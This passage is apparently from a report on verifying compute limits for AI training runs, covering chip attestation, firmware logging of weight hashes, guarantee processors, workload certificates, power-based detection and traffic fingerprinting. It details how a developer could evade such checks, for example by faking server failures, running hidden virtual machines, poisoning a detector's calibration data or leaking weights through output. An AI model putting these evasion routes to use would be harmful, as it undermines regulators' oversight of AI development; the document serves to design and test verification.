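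NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence offers weaker evidence of cluster membership for Blackwell and newer chips in ordinary mode. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026), and data-centre customers can use it for free.

The service's agent collects signed measurements from each GPU. NVIDIA checks them daily or on demand, and customers can download reports of the results. A reviewer who received these reports would learn which genuine GPUs were in the developer's fleet each day. For the invented run, the reports would cover 1,474,560 results over 90 days.

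The evidence on location is weaker. Fleet Intelligence groups servers into "compute zones" by the physical or cloud location where the customer enrolled them. NVIDIA's announcement of the finished service describes no independent check of that location. Before the release, TRT World reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated a way to estimate a chip's position from how long the chip takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* compared the method's accuracy to that of other internet-based services.

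The round-trip time of a reply limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip signs a fresh nonce and the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 km away. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone nearer the server has the chip's key. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could show that a chip was probably in the right country, but is unlikely to show that it was in the right building, because moving a chip 10 km further away would add only about a tenth of a millisecond to the round trip.

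Fleet Intelligence doesn't record what the chips are working on. NVIDIA's list of what the agent monitors includes power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory, errors, network use and software such as drivers and containers, but not the training program's hash, the dataset or the number of steps. High utilisation for 90 days would fit the approved run, but it would also fit any other large training run. NVIDIA describes signatures only for the integrity measurements. The utilisation figures come from software on a server that the developer controls, so they are closer to the developer's own account than to a measurement signed by the chip.

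### Ninety days of changes

Suppose the invented run uses Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. At launch, the reviewer issues a nonce for each server. Each server returns one report on its virtual machine and eight on its GPUs, totaling 2,048 + 16,384 = 18,432 reports. The reviewer checks the signatures, compares the firmware and virtual machine images with the plan, and looks up each GPU on the approved list. It also checks that no GPU appears twice, because a developer short of hardware might try to count the same chips in two servers.

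The reviewer should use its own clock to record when it issued each nonce and when the report came back. The GPU must have signed the report between those two times.

Suppose one server a day breaks down during the job and the developer replaces it with a spare. The job stops, the new server submits nine reports with a fresh nonce, and the other servers replace their session keys, because the failed server knew them. The job then resumes from the last saved weights. The program logs the step number and the identities of the GPUs that left and joined.

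After 90 replacements, the reviewer has 810 more reports and 720 more GPU identities. The final list contains 17,104 GPUs, although no more than 16,384 ever worked at once. The plan should include the spares, because if it approved exactly 16,384 identities, an honest developer would break it at the first replacement. The reviewer also has to add up each GPU's own working time, because multiplying 17,104 GPUs by 90 days would overstate the chip time by 4.4%.

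The reviewer can verify when a chip joined more easily than when it left, because a broken GPU can't sign a final report. Its departure appears only in the remaining servers' log, which can show only that it stopped responding. A developer could exploit this by declaring a healthy server broken and using it for something else. If the developer did this once a day and never returned a server, the diverted servers would accumulate 32,040 GPU-days by the end of the run, or 2.2% of its total. The reviewer could ask to inspect the removed servers, or require proof that the developer had sent the broken GPUs back to NVIDIA.

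## Records the chip makes without the developer's software

If a developer falsely declares a server broken and gives it other work, the server stops writing to the run's log. That log depends on software the developer starts, such as PAL\*M's measuring program or the attestor in *Training Witnesses*. A reviewer can check that this software is genuine, but it records only the jobs that run under it.

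If the chip's own firmware kept the log, every program on the GPU would leave entries in it, including programs the developer never mentioned. To hide a job, the developer would have to disable the logger or make it record false entries, which is harder than running the job without logging software. NVIDIA's GPUs sign reports of their firmware and settings but not of the work they do, so chip-level logs are still mostly proposals.

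### Fingerprints of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the firmware fingerprint the model itself (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). During training, each GPU's memory holds a part of the model's weights, called a shard, and every step changes it. The contents of a shard therefore depend on everything the program has done so far, including the starting weights, the settings, and the data and their order. The scheme has six steps:

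1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the GPU and briefly freezes its work.
2. The GPU copies its shard to the server, where the developer stores it.
3. The firmware hashes the shard. It keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
4. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the random seed, the data in order, and copies of the full weights saved at intervals.
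5. An inspector picks GPUs at random and reads the hashes stored on them.
6. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching shard and a transcript of the training that led to it.

The snapshots have to happen at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could put fake weights in memory just before each one. Only the hash leaves the developer's control, so the inspector learns practically nothing about the weights from the log.

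Shavit's examples use an average of one snapshot per GPU every ten days. At that rate, the invented run would produce about 147,000 hashes in 90 days. If the developer diverted one more server to other training each day, about 3,200 hashes would not match any transcript of the approved run.

Each GPU rarely takes a snapshot, but in a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, one would freeze every 53 seconds, and the others might have to wait for it. Suppose each shard is 10 GB. At 51.6 GB per second, a speed that Asad and Grunseid measured between processor and GPU with confidential mode off, the copy would take 0.2 seconds and stall the cluster about 0.4% of the time. At the 3.5 GB per second they measured with the mode on, it would take nearly three seconds and stall the cluster about 5% of the time. Shavit recommends setting the snapshot rate as low as detection allows.

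### How many GPUs to inspect

Shavit wants inspectors to examine GPUs physically, because someone with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its signing mechanism but would find it hard to hide the damage. The inspector checks that the serial number matches the one requested, reads the hashes, and looks for tampering with the logging hardware. Inspecting every GPU would be too expensive, so inspectors have to decide how many are enough.

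Suppose the developer owns 100,000 GPUs and finishes the approved run. It then secretly trains the same model for another 90 days, using another 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The number of inspections needed to catch this with probability *p* is

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))

where

- *H* is the compute to detect, here 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations
- *a* is the most that one GPU can do in a day, here 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations
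- *T* is the length of the secret training, here 90 days
- *C* is the number of GPUs the developer owns
- *f* is the number of snapshots per GPU per day
- *Tm* is the time between rounds of inspection, here 30 days.

The formula assumes that the developer runs its GPUs at full speed, because that minimizes the number used for the secret training. That number is about 6,550 here, so a randomly chosen GPU has a 6.6% chance of being one of them. The chance that a GPU has logged at least one snapshot in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. Each inspection therefore has a 6.2% chance of finding an incriminating hash, and a 90% chance of finding at least one takes 36 inspections, or 12 GPUs a month over three rounds. If the secret training ran at 40% of peak speed like the approved run, it would occupy 16,384 GPUs and 14 inspections would be enough.

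A smaller run occupies fewer GPUs and is harder to find. Shavit calculated the inspections needed each year for a 90% chance of catching runs that last 30 days:

| Size of the run | Developer owns 100,000 GPUs | Developer owns 10 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ operations (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 771 | 77,200 |
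| 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations | 60 | 6,020 |

To catch a run the size of GPT-3, the inspector would have to visit almost a quarter of the 100,000 GPUs every year, so the scheme suits only the largest runs. Shavit also estimated that checking ten million GPUs worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. That would require about 232 inspectors if each handled 1,000 GPUs a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

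Shavit counts only snapshots taken after the run has passed its limit, because the developer could have stopped legally before then. The calculation therefore covers runs of at least twice the limit, so a developer who exceeded it by 10% would probably go undetected. An inspector trying to catch smaller overruns would have to plan for a smaller *H* and inspect more GPUs.

### Whether the explanation is true

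A shard holds millions of values. Even if the inspector rounded each one to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^(1,000,000) possible shards, so nobody would arrive at the logged one by luck. A single hash is therefore strong evidence, provided the developer can't invent a false history that ends at the same shard.

The verifier tests the transcript by replaying parts of it, much as in *Training Witnesses*. In Shavit's version, this happens on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the verifier never sees the data. Shavit builds on an older technique called proof of learning, in which someone proves they own a model by showing how they trained it. Other researchers had already published ways to fool the original version. The developer in Shavit's setting also knows the true training history and might use more computing power on a forgery than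 the training took. Shavit leaves a provably secure method to future work.

A developer could falsely claim that the logged shard was the random starting weights and that no training had taken place. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring the developer to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known program, so that the verifier can regenerate them. This also stops a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones.

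A stronger defence is for the developer to commit to the data and settings before training starts. The shard doesn't exist at that point, so the developer can't prepare a false history that ends at it. Registering hashes of the data and configuration in the approved plan already provides most of this commitment. The defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data comes from the model's own attempts during training.

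The firmware also needs the location of the weights in memory, which varies between programs. Shavit suggests logging the developer's claimed locations together with the compiled code, so that an inspector can check them later. GPUs also run jobs such as climate models, and Shavit found no simple way for firmware to distinguish these from training. Some GPUs would therefore need an exemption, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

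All of this requires the chip's maker to write and sign the logging firmware, and to stop owners from reinstalling older signed versions that lack logging.

### Performance counters

A performance counter is a register that counts events on a chip, such as arithmetic operations or memory reads. Petrie and Aarne list operation counts, memory access patterns and use of the links between chips among the data that a verifier could get from counters.

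Operation counts are close to ideal evidence for checking a compute limit. Each GPU in the invented run performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day and 3.1 × 10²¹ over 90 days, and the sum over all 16,384 GPUs should match the 5.1 × 10²⁵ in the plan. The total would also expose a change in batch size, which a step count misses. Heavy, regular traffic between GPUs would help distinguish training from answering users' queries. Counters are nearly useless for checking what data a model was trained on, because the same model trained on news articles or on protein sequences would produce almost the same numbers.

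Confidential mode switches the counters off so that a machine's owner can't use them to spy on a tenant. It also disables fine-grained timers and the profiling of kernels (the individual programs that a GPU runs). Someone who knew how many operations each kernel performed, and how long each took, could work out much about the size and structure of a secret model. A developer under review has the same secrets to protect. The reviewer wants confidential mode on because it makes the other evidence trustworthy, but it also removes the most direct evidence of compute.

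The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the spy needs a reading for every kernel, while the reviewer needs only one total per GPU per day. If the firmware added up the counts internally and signed a daily total, the invented run would produce 1.47 million numbers, and a spy would learn little from them except how hard each GPU had worked. NVIDIA's list of claims contains no such total. Adding one would probably require new firmware but not a new chip, though only NVIDIA can say whether its counters are accurate enough.

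The chip could also record its power use, which Petrie and Aarne consider difficult to falsify without physically changing the hardware. An early prototype of their design measured power at high resolution. They suggest combining several sources, since a cheating developer would then have to falsify all of them consistently.

Software could use such readings to classify a job as permitted or forbidden, but it would sometimes wrongly flag honest developers, and a determined developer could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. Petrie and Aarne propose keeping the old readings and scanning them again with each improved classifier, so a developer who escaped detection at first would still risk being caught later.

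### The guarantee processor

In Petrie and Aarne's own design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), the guarantee processor, rather than the accelerator, keeps the records. This processor also forms encrypted clusters, and it sits with the accelerator inside a sealed enclosure that resists tampering or shows signs of it.

The processor is separate so that outsiders can realistically audit it. An accelerator is very large and full of trade secrets, whereas a small processor could have a published design that auditors compare with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne would also let buyers install guarantee processors from several manufacturers and compare their outputs to expose a flaw in any one of them.

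In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls a component called an interlock, which all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. The verifier then needs to trust much less of the accelerator's internal workings. The network card is the most promising place for a third party to build this, because it already handles the traffic between servers, and because data-centre owners can swap it for another maker's. But traffic between the eight GPUs in one server wouldn't pass through the network card, so the card would probably have to treat each server as a unit.

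The simplest use of the design is transparent logging, which Petrie and Aarne take from Shavit. The device hashes the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores the hashes. An auditor later asks for the full snapshots, plus the code and data that explain how the accelerator got from one to the next. The device could also log the kernels that ran and the traffic between chips. Transparent logging needs little invention, but it exposes secrets to the auditor and takes a lot of skilled engineers' time. The developer could instead keep the log sealed unless there is an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or the regulator could receive it only after a delay.

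A more ambitious version checks the work as it happens. The developer's software declares each operation, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random portion and compares the results. Petrie and Aarne would make the processor about as powerful as one of the 192 cores on a Blackwell chip, enough to check roughly 0.5% of the work. They estimate that each accelerator would generate about 10 KB of declarations per second. Over the 90 days of the invented run, that is 78 GB per GPU, which is easy to store. The whole cluster would generate 1.3 million GB, so the devices would have to analyse the record in pieces. Petrie and Aarne regard this version as the most valuable part to develop, but think it needs significant research first.

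### Counting operations across thousands of chips

Their worked example is a count of the operations that went into a model. Adding up the totals of individual chips isn't enough, because the verifier needs to know which chips' work contributed to which result. The interlocks keep track of this as data moves:

1. Each accelerator switches off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. Its interlock creates a new session identifier and sets that session's count to zero.
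3. The interlock attaches its whole log to any data it sends. The log lists every session that could have influenced the data, with an operation count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions it hasn't seen to its own log. For those it already has, it keeps the higher count.

The total for any piece of data is the sum of the counts in its log.

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If B reported a total of 3,000 and A added that to its own 2,000, A's total would be 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, A's log contains 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct 3,000.

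At 28 bytes per accelerator, the log for the hypothetical run would be under half a megabyte, far less than the data that GPUs exchange. An accelerator that streams data may perform more operations after the log is sent, so the interlock adds a margin to the operation count and stops the stream if the accelerator exceeds the total.

A developer could also try to bring in the weights from an earlier run disguised as training data, which would hide the operations used to produce them. The interlock hashes whatever enters from outside, and an auditor later confirms that it was genuine data. Alternatively, the rules could impose a waiting period on outside data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if each run may use up to 10²⁶ operations and its output must wait three months before entering another run, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations.

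Repeated and abandoned steps make the total ambiguous. If the developer goes back to saved weights without switching the accelerators off, the counts continue and the total includes the discarded work. If it switches them off first, the new sessions start at zero and the total leaves that work out. A reviewer who wanted to put an upper bound on all the compute a run used would have to collect the final log of every session.

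The scheme also assumes that each interlock has an accurate count for its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this count from performance counters, from the kernels or, approximately, from power use. The bookkeeping between chips looks fairly well worked out, so the accuracy of the total probably depends on the counts from each chip.

### How soon such hardware could arrive

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions:

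| Option | Security | Delay and dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into new accelerators | Strongest, since signals inside a chip are hardest to alter | Slowest, needs the maker, and leaves existing chips uncovered |
| Attach it to existing accelerators | Weaker, because an attacker can separate it from the accelerator more easily | Faster and less dependent on the maker |
| Change the firmware | Better than software because of secure boot, but physical attacks can defeat some versions and auditors can't easily inspect it | Fast, but the maker must write or sign it |
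| Run software in a TEE on the main processor | Probably not safe against a skilled attacker with the machine in hand | Fastest, and third parties can build it |

The software option brings back the original limitation because a developer can run a job without the software. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already working on records of this kind in 2025.

For integrated hardware, Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to figures from Epoch AI, a research institute. The new chips would therefore displace the old ones 3.7 to 7.9 years after the makers begin serious work, or between late 2030 and late 2034 if they began in January 2027. This range is rough, and it would lengthen if computing power grew more slowly,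 because old chips would stay competitive for longer.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the second half of the decade. They thought a retrofit or firmware update could be in place within two to four years if it fitted modern hardware easily. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper on restricting access to AI models, predicts that older chips will run for years during the transition with few guarantees or none. A reviewer would then have to write plans that specify the newer chips, or accept weaker evidence from the older ones.

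### What exists so far

ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, commissioned the flexHEG reports. Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a working version at $10 million to $100 million, which is small next to the cost of the training runs it would check. The staffing estimates for its four parts (the enclosure, the processor, the record of operations and the automatic checks) add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. The existing prototype measures power and is far from a processor that sits on the data path.

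*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that doesn't rely on the chip. It would use passive optical splitters to copy the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, then hash the copy. The parts are already on sale, but the proposal is still conceptual. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens a second would send out only about 40 GB per second. These records would reveal little about the training steps inside the cluster.

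The nearest thing in wide use is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, although NVIDIA describes chip signatures only for the service's integrity checks. The service was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre GPUs must use it to prove where the chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that NVIDIA will also send inspectors to the sites. These checks are meant to stop smuggling, but they might also help a regulator outside the United States, because developers who rent from these companies will be using GPUs that already have the Fleet Intelligence agent installed.

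### The back-door objection

Some buyers fear that a chip that reports on its owner could also let someone else spy on the owner or control the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks in advanced AI chips. Chinese officials have warned NVIDIA against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. When NVIDIA announced its monitoring service, it said that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

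NVIDIA defends the service by saying that it only monitors GPUs. The customer installs the agent, and its source code is public. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that if NVIDIA found smuggled GPUs in China this way, it could not switch them off. Sharma (2026), who worries about remote shutdown in the newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, accepts that "Telemetry alone does not shut down a chip", because some other mechanism has to act on the readings. Sharma also found no widely documented case of a chipmaker admitting that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

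Reporting and control place different requirements on a chip's design. Shavit's logger needs a way to write a hash and a way for the owner to hand it over, but it doesn't need a way for an outsider to stop the chip, unless the design makes the chip wait for a server's acknowledgement. Petrie and Aarne note that a device that only attests can leave updates to the owner, because each statement identifies the rules it was made under. Such a device also needs an enclosure that reveals tampering, but not one that destroys the chip in response.

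Openness is harder to achieve. NVIDIA's agent is open source, but much of the firmware beneath it is not. A suspicious buyer can read the code that sends the readings but can't tell from it what else the chip does. This is the main argument for a guarantee processor with a published design.

The full flexHEG design goes well beyond reporting. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe optional rules that the processor would enforce. For example, it might refuse to run the accelerator unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months. They propose safeguards, such as requiring several parties to approve each update and making it impossible to trigger the tamper response remotely. But even if several parties must approve each update, an owner who has to install updates to keep a chip running has given others some control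 over it.

Owners also have reason to doubt that a report-only system will stay report-only. Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for many cloud companies in about a year, with no new hardware needed. US Representative Bill Foster plans a bill that would let a chip run only with a valid licence, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli news report from November 2026. A developer asked to accept a logger for the sake of an approved plan could reasonably want the hardware itself to limit what the system can do, with no licence check or remote command that a later firmware update could switch on.

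## Completeness: whether anything else ran

Suppose every record from the invented run is true. The firmware reports match the plan, the log ends at step 777,600, and all 17,104 GPUs are on the approved list. The developer could still have trained a second model and signed nothing about it. The signed statements about the approved run would still be correct, because none of them rules out other work on the chips.

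The unrecorded work could have happened in three places:

| Gap | Example in the invented run | Why the signed records stay valid |
|---|---|---|
| Other work on a listed chip | During a pause for repairs, the GPUs train a different model for 15 minutes | The log covers only the approved job |
| Listed chips outside attested mode | The developer declares a healthy server broken and runs it in ordinary mode | The server's earlier reports were accurate when its GPUs signed them |
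| Chips never listed | The developer rents 1,000 more GPUs in another city | No record mentions those chips |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, treats checking how known data centres are used and searching for hidden ones as separate problems. A method that accounts for every hour on the listed chips won't find a chip that is missing from the list.

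### A second virtual machine

Gloria Z's case of two virtual machines on the same hardware falls in the first row. The operator controls the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines and shares the hardware among them. The operator can therefore start a second machine, hidden from the first, that runs a different model or skips the monitoring. The reviewer could collect reports suggesting that every GPU is fully occupied with approved work while 1% of the computing goes to something else.

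One percent sounds harmless, so she works out what it amounts to in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs over 100 days:

10,000 GPUs × 1% × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations.

That is close to 10²⁴, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Reaching it exactly would take 116 days, so her rough figure of 100 days is reasonable if the diverted GPUs always run at peak speed. At 40% of peak, they would need 289 days.

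The same share of the invented run, at 40% of peak, comes to

16,384 GPUs × 1% × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 5.1 × 10²³ operations,

or half the threshold. Two percent would reach it. A developer who falsely declared one server broken every day, and so gained 32,040 GPU-days, would have enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

NVIDIA requires all eight GPUs on these servers to belong to the same virtual machine, which makes a second one harder to use. The hypervisor would have to take the GPUs away from the approved job, which would end their encrypted session. The easiest time to do this is during a pause that would happen anyway. If a server fails every day, the developer could take one percent of its time for hidden work by adding 14.4 minutes to each restart. The log would show how long each pause lasted, but the reviewer would have only the developer's explanation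 of what the GPUs did during it. A limit on pauses in the approved plan would at least cap the amount of hidden work.

Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems with no settled design. She hopes several imperfect checks will work together, because a cheating developer would have to keep its false story consistent across all of them.

### A certificate for every job

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the accelerators and main processors sign a workload certificate for each job, describing how the job produced its results. PAL\*M's signed statements are similar, but the developer decides when to ask for one. For the set of certificates to be complete, the chip would have to issue one for every job, whether or not the developer asked for it.

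Secure boot would prevent jobs from running without a certificate by making the chip accept only system software (firmware and operating system) that certifies everything it runs. The firmware that NVIDIA signs today runs CUDA programs without recording what they are, so someone would have to write new system software, and the chip's maker or the verifier would have to approve it.

Secure boot would also have to be permanent, but many chips let their owners switch it off. A firmware update could probably remove that option, although Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers who tried this before left flaws that attackers could exploit.

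With such software in place, a job would go through four stages:

1. The developer declares whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data.
2. The system software tests the declaration against the code or the data moving through the chips. During training, for example, the GPUs should regularly combine their results to update the weights.
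3. The system software checks that the model, data and code meet the rules, or signs a record that lets the verifier check later.
4. The verifier checks that no certificate is missing.

Baker and colleagues offer four methods for the last stage, and a verifier could combine them. The simplest is a counter in secure storage that goes up by one with each certificate. A GPU that worked through the whole invented run, with one restart a day, would have issued 91 certificates. If the counter read 92, the developer would have to explain the missing certificate.

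The chip could instead keep the certificates in memory that only the system software can edit. This memory is erased when the power goes off. To detect this, the verifier would send the chip an encrypted password at start-up and ask for it back later. A chip that had restarted in between could not return it.

The system software could also write the GPU-hours used into each certificate. The certificates for the hypothetical run should add up to about 35.4 million GPU-hours, and a developer who withheld one would have hours it couldn't account for. This check works only if the verifier knows how many chips there are and how long they were running.

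The last method is offline licensing, in which a chip limits its own functions unless it receives confirmation that its certificates have arrived. This would put a good deal of pressure on the developer to hand over the certificates, but it would also let the verifier disable the chips, which owners fear. Baker and colleagues therefore describe a variant in which the developer's own chips grant the licences and the verifier only watches the requests.

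A listed GPU could still run other firmware for a weekend. To detect this, Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances on every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. Restoring the approved firmware afterward wouldn't reset the count. NVIDIA's list of claims shows no sign of such a counter. The verifier could also set a time limit on its unannounced requests that is too short for the developer to swap the firmware back before answering.

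### What the certificates don't yet solve

The second stage is probably the hardest part of the protocol, because the developer has a strong incentive to disguise a forbidden job. The system software can't reliably identify the training data and the model just from what enters and leaves the cluster. A developer could encode a hidden model's weights in harmless-looking output, or generate its training data inside the cluster so that nothing suspicious enters. Baker and colleagues list recognizing models and data despite such tricks as an open research problem.

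A developer could also mix chips that follow the protocol with chips that don't, which could exchange data without logging it. A modified main processor could also send a GPU unlogged instructions. To prevent this, each chip would have to verify that its neighbours run the required software, much as a guarantee processor would admit only approved chips to an encrypted cluster. Non-AI jobs have no weights to declare, so they would again need separate rules.

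Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing the chips, which they calculate would cost $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each. They say the existing features may still turn out to be secure enough, but they also want checks that don't depend on the chip.

### Adding up the chip time

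One such check is to compare the total time the chips were running with the time that the declared work should have taken. An electricity meter on each server can show when its GPUs were active. Baker and colleagues then calculate how much of that time the declared work explains:

explained GPU-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per GPU-hour × expected utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. At the developer's figure of 40%, the invented run's 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations account for all 35.4 million GPU-hours. But the reviewer can't simply accept that figure, because a developer that had secretly reached 50% could have finished the approved training in 72 days and used the other 18 for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to assume a high utilisation, and note that training runs commonly reach about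 50%.

That assumption can cast suspicion on an honest developer. If the reviewer assumes 50% utilisation and the true figure is 40%, the declared work accounts for only 28.3 million GPU-hours. The remaining 7.1 million could have supplied about 10²⁵ operations at the run's actual speed, 20 times as many as the 1% job would need. To find a job that small, the reviewer would need to know the true utilisation to within about 0.4 percentage points. Baker and colleagues report that Meta's throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day while it trained its Llama 3 models, which is more than the job would take.

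The reviewer could instead estimate the number of operations from the energy used, but this has a similar problem, because the energy per operation varies with the chip's temperature, its clock speed and the type of arithmetic. Training software also recalculates some intermediate results to save memory, so a developer could pass off hidden work as recalculation unless the plan limited the amount of recalculation.

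These totals cover a listed chip in any mode if the meter belongs to the reviewer. They could reveal a second training run that used a fifth of the cluster, but they are too coarse to reveal one that used a hundredth.

### Reading the power supply

The pattern of power use might show whether anything else ran, even when the totals can't. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with a current probe clamped to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200. The probe took almost 200,000 readings a second over 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training.

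Kimpson's detector is trained only on the declared work, here inference and idling, and flags any five-second window that looks different. It raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows are flagged. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among the declared inference. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It also caught training that ran as a second process on the same GPU as inference.

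The weak point is the recording of declared work, which has to come from the developer's own chips. If the reviewer forgets to record idling, the mistake is obvious because the alarm sounds almost continuously whenever the GPU is idle. Other errors give no such warning. When Kimpson included idling in the recording used to set the alarm threshold but not in the one used to train the detector, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarm on declared inference or idling.

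A developer could cause a silent failure on purpose by running a little training during the recording. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold was enough to hide one run in which training shared the GPU with inference. A reviewer can test a detector by openly running training. This test exposed the failure caused by the idling, but it would not have exposed the added training, because the detector still recognised more than 99% of windows when training had the GPU to itself.

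The experiment supports a check on a data centre that has declared only inference. An approved training run is a harder case because the declared and hidden work would both be training, and Kimpson didn't test it. A second run with the same code and different data would probably draw almost the same current. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per GPU, 16,384 GPUs would also produce about 45,000 false alarms a day, although the per-GPU rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm.

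A reviewer who measured the whole building's power draw would need fewer sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm of training, in which GPUs draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data at two readings a second, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

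They then simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only large variations in the amount of work per step succeeded, concealing up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, the disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267%.

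Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger their detector. The method is also designed to detect one dominant training run. Their simulated site always had four small training jobs in the background, which together drew 5% of the peak power, so a hidden job that used 1% of the chips would blend in. They searched for rhythms of roughly one step a second, whereas the invented run takes ten seconds per step. A building-wide meter seems most useful after the approved run ends, to show whether the developer has started another large run on the same chips, whether or not they are in attested mode.

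### Fingerprints of the traffic

A hidden model is of limited use to the developer if its weights can't leave the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* relies on this. It proposes placing a device between the cluster and the outside world to hash everything that enters and leaves.

Before the data leaves, the device removes places where the developer could hide a message. Network packets have header fields that can take almost any value, so the device overwrites them with random numbers. To generate these numbers, the developer and the verifier each commit to a value before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither party controls the result. The device also sends packets on a fixed schedule, because the developer could otherwise signal through the gaps between them.

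The device hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the developer can confirm that no data leaks out with the hashes. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the original data to a secure facility and show which declared job produced it. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

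A developer could still smuggle data out in a language model's output, because the output can vary slightly when a verifier repeats the calculation. This variation could hide about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a 1 TB model in under three days. More repeatable calculations would reduce the amount that could be hidden, and a cluster that only trains has far fewer tokens to hide data in. In the invented run, most of the large files leaving the site should be saved weights, whose hashes the reviewer can compare with the log.

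So far the researchers have only simulated the device in software, at about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, but they expect specialised hardware to keep up. The design would work on listed chips in any mode, because it needs nothing from them. However, it can't prevent hidden computation whose result stays in the building or is very small, such as the answer to one research question. It also depends on physical monitoring to make sure that no other cable or transmitter carries data out.

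Taps inside the cluster would capture more of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest recording random samples of the data that servers exchange, then rerunning some of the kernels. Sampling is necessary because one server's traffic, at around 100 GB per second, would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. In confidential mode, a tap would also record only encrypted data unless the developer shared the keys with a chip that both sides had secured.

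The reviewer could also test what is in the chips' memory. Gloria Z describes a challenge in which a GPU must quickly run a calculation on a particular piece of data, and the answer arrives too late if the data isn't already in the GPU's fast memory. Baker and colleagues suggest filling most of a cluster's memory with known data and asking for it back. This could be a good test for servers that the developer calls spare, because a server full of the reviewer's random numbers has little room for a model. It is less practical during the approved run, when the memory is in use.

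### Chips that nobody listed

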